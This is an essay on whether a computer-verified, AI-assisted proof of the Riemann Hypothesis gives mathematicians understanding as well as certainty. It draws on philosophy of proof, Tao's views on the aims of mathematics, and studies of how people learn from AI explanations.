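Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, and that a computer is just another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary proofs also depend on experience, since anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on their memory and on the paper. Errors can also go unnoticed in a proof short enough to survey. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

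Teller's reply seems right about whether the theorem is true, and it also helps to distinguish two kinds of AI result. A language model that announces a theorem without a proof is very like Simon, but a model that supplies Lean code is much less like him, because people can check the code with programs that don't depend on the model.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He reduced the problem to several thousand arrangements and used computers to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems that ruled out the alternatives.

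Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent years checking Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. According to the Indian Express, this prompted Hales to look for a way to have a computer check the proof. He and his colleagues finished a formal version of around 500,000 lines in 2014, after about 20 work-years.

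The people who wrote those lines learned a good deal because they had to work out what each step of the proof meant. Peter Scholze's experience is an even better example. In 2020 he asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his theorems because, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* explains, nobody else knew the area well enough to do it. They confirmed the argument within half a year. Scholze later wrote that he had not understood why his argument worked when he made the request, and that he saw the reason during the formalisation.

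AI removes most of this labour. Claude took 11 days to write its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the Indian Express. But people learn by working through the steps themselves, and without that work they can verify a result and still not understand it.

### Opacity and understanding

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a similar problem with computer simulations in a 2009 paper. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. A forecaster, for example, can read any line of a weather program but can't follow the trillions of calculations behind tomorrow's forecast. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, by nature, could never know everything relevant.

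By this definition, the Riemann Hypothesis proof was opaque to everyone on the day Levent Alpöge released it. It may not be essentially opaque, though. Nobody will read and understand all 17 million lines, but the same proof may have a shorter form that people can follow.

Even someone who read every line might not understand the proof. Henri Poincaré remarked that knowing how the pieces move isn't enough to understand a game of chess. An observer could confirm that every move was legal without understanding why White won.

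Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) treats understanding as a skill. On his account, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Anyone who understands that a gas consists of moving molecules can tell that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, since the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Understanding is therefore more than a feeling, because other people can test for it. It also depends on the person, so a theory may be intelligible to one generation of scientists and not to another.

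### Explaining the Riemann proof

Alpöge admitted that he didn't fully understand his own proof. According to Mint, he said he was presenting it before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of highly symmetrical functions, among the gaps in his knowledge. He based his summary of Claude's parts of the argument on a machine-written summary, and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

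He started from a new proof that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats. So if the polynomial has degree 1,000 and is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

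Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In a passage of his note that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with suggesting a chain of length √X, where X is the number up to which the argument counts primes. For primes up to a million, this means about 1,000 links.

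Alpöge also wrote that he had a strong intuition the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". He was right about its length. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter Lean versions five days later, again with Claude's help. Rubinstein, who had repeated the checks on the original, found no errors in the shorter of the two. Two long accounts in ordinary mathematical language followed, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

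| Version | Length | Status at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Passed independent checks |
| Sernau's more readable Lean code | About 300,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
| Sernau's compact Lean code | About 76,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
| Rubinstein's written account | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's written account | 1,155 pages | No full human review |
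| The rh-lean-roadmap project's written account | 1,687 pages | No full human review |

Someone reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, could finish the compact code in about 26 days, instead of more than 16 years. They would still be reading code, and the shortest version isn't necessarily the clearest, which is presumably why Sernau's group published two versions.

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000. Alpöge expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary, so the length is a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof needs.

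Rubinstein's account is the most useful so far. It presents the basic argument in 15 steps and links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves, which are a type of cubic equation. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct highly divisible objects that can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size has to be zero. Divisibility seems to play the same role here as repeated zeros do in Stepanov's method, since an object has to be large to be so divisible or to have so many repeated zeros.

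A reader who understands this much has some idea of why the proof might work, but is far from able to check it. Several intermediate results in Rubinstein's second version, dated 22 November, still lacked a proof that researchers could readily follow. He also wrote that version with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. All three written accounts rely on AI, so people trying to understand the proof also have to worry about whether its explanation is right.

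On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a broader class of zeta functions. The code compiled, but it assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems. Extending a method used to be a good sign that somebody understood it, but an AI system may now be able to extend one for people who don't understand it.

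Experts can sometimes understand an AI proof quickly. OpenAI released a proof that no zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8, a weaker result than the full Riemann hypothesis. Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Aaronson thinks this weaker result already has most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. If so, mathematicians already had most of the practical benefit, from a proof they could follow, before Alpöge's proof appeared.

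### Whether a verdict is enough

Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, so many experts were more interested in why it was true than in confirmation that it was. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but he told the New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true," according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The same article reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

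Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge had found the book that contains the proof, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. Finding it was still an achievement, because nearly every book in such a library is nonsense.

People who are content to rely on a checker can compare it to other instruments, such as the microscopes that biologists trust without being able to derive the optics. Hindustan Times points out that Lean's kernel, unlike a language model, applies fixed rules and doesn't guess. A verdict from such a program is useful even without reasons. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the condition that the generalized Riemann Hypothesis holds. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose guarantee depended on it. The new proof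 removes that condition, whether or not anyone understands it. Little changes in practice, because computer scientists have had another test with an unconditional guarantee since 2002. Theorems that need broader versions of the hypothesis are still conditional.

A microscope shows a biologist something that may suggest a new idea, but the kernel returns only an acceptance or an error. The ideas are all in the code, and somebody still has to work out what they are.

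In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs must be intelligible and shareable. They say a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle a mathematician can check it alone. They concede that in practice mathematicians trust one another about areas outside their expertise, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

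These concessions weaken the argument for refusing to call the Lean code a proof. Someone who runs a verified checker on the code relies less on testimony than someone who cites a long paper they haven't read. But De Toffoli and Duede have a strong case that the code doesn't yet explain anything to anyone. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

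Others expect verification to come first and understanding later. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. Aaronson thinks the work will probably take years. Lean can help, because anyone who simplifies the code can immediately check whether the new version still proves the theorem. Without this check, people who cut 99.6% of a proof would have to worry that they had cut something essential.

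A simple explanation may not exist, though. Twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, the best proof was much shorter but still needed a computer to rule out 633 arrangements. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Alpöge's proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for. A simple explanation seems more likely here than for the four-colour theorem, because Rubinstein has found an outline with recognisable ideas in it, not just a long list of cases.

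Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams also set out to review the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, while Brunner and colleagues were already building on it. Both responses are reasonable, because a researcher can use the fact that the hypothesis is false without understanding the proof, but has to know how the proof works to find a faster algorithm.

### Tao on the aims of mathematics

Terence Tao thinks the dispute arises because mathematicians have never had to say exactly what they want. His essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao 2026), based on a lecture he gave in July, lists several goals besides solving problems, such as developing theories, understanding the world and training students. Solving problems used to advance these other goals too, because someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people then learned and used elsewhere. The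 number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress. AI systems can now raise that number without advancing the other goals.

Tao describes five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the field's standard theory. He calls the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. AI has greatly accelerated the first two, so he expects proofs to pile up before each later stage.

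Better writing by AI may not clear the backlog of results that nobody understands. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows the reader where the author struggled. A polished AI text may present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones, and Tao thinks such a text can be easy to read but hard to learn from. As a student, he found Jean Bourgain's difficult papers frustrating, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

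In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its manuscripts, Tao said, according to the Indian Express, that continuing to optimise blindly for problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and a machine that goes straight to the solution may leave people with no reason to explore the alternatives.

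Some of this loss is real, but people can keep exploring a problem after it has been solved. Mathematicians have published hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem. The stronger worry is about careers. Universities and journals reward whoever is first, so a young researcher may get little credit for explaining what a machine has already proved. Tao wants to change this by giving more credit for exposition and refereeing.

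Tao also suggests that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's release would have failed this test. Applied strictly, the rule would also have kept the code from Rubinstein and Sernau, who have done much to make it shorter and clearer. It seems better to release the code and treat the result as incomplete.

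### Testing whether someone understands

Tao's talk is a test of understanding if the audience asks questions. Otherwise, someone could read out slides that an AI system had written.

Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed a similar test in *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguish three ways AI can contribute to understanding. It can reveal things that people couldn't otherwise observe or calculate, suggest surprising ideas that people then work out for themselves, or understand something itself and teach it to people. In the test for the third, a human student learns a theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, and a referee then questions them separately in a range of situations. If the referee can't find a difference in quality between their explanations, Krenn and colleagues would grant that even a machine teacher understands the theory.

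So far, Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof fits the second description better than the third. Claude produced ideas that left Alpöge "in awe", but he couldn't yet explain all of them to anyone else.

People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then asked them to write down how the devices work. Most people lowered their ratings after trying. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), warn that scientists who rely on AI may be prone to this illusion and two others. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the AI tools, and they may believe the tools' output reflects no particular standpoint. Messeri and Crockett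 fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less. Their paper draws on earlier research about people and doesn't measure how common these illusions are among scientists who use AI.

At least three tests are harder to fool than a person's own opinion, and Stepanov's method is simple enough to try them on:

- New cases: if the polynomial is zero 20 times over at each solution instead of ten, what happens to the limit on the number of solutions? (It halves, to 50.)
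- Rebuilding: can the reader close the page and explain why there are at most 100 solutions?
- Planted errors: would the reader object to a version that multiplies 1,000 by ten and concludes that there are at most 10,000 solutions?

The third question is a good one because the conclusion is true despite the mistake. If there are at most 100 solutions, there are also at most 10,000, so someone who only checks whether the conclusion is true will miss the mistake.

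No single test is enough to establish understanding. The transformer that forecast planetary orbits could handle new cases even though its law of gravity was nonsensical, a student can memorise an argument without understanding it, and a careful proofreader can catch a wrong sign without following the proof.

Researchers have used such tests on explanations from AI systems, though mostly on easier material. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) showed people a language model's answer to a question and its explanation, then asked them to predict the model's answers to related questions. If the explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanations often led people to the wrong prediction, and the more plausible ones were no more reliable.

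Lisa Schut and colleagues got a more encouraging result with chess. They extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated those ideas. All four then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. With only four players, some of the improvement could be luck or practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn from a system that can't explain its moves in words.

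How much students learn from AI help depends on how they use it. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people who read a language model's explanations of maths problems did better on later problems than people who saw only the correct answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. But in a study of nearly a thousand school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice and 17% worse in an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as the control group. A scientist who has only ever discussed a proof with an AI system open could just as easily overestimate how much they have learned.

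People often miss errors in explanations that sound convincing. When Chenglei Si and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims using ChatGPT's explanations, participants tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. These findings are a reason for caution about a 1,687-page account that nobody has fully reviewed.

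These studies involved school mathematics, general knowledge and chess, so they are only a rough guide to how a number theorist will cope with the Riemann proof. Mathematicians could run a better test by changing a few steps in a finished section of one of the written accounts, keeping each step plausible, and counting how many of the changes an expert reader finds. Where the account follows the Lean code closely, they could use the code to confirm that each original step was right.
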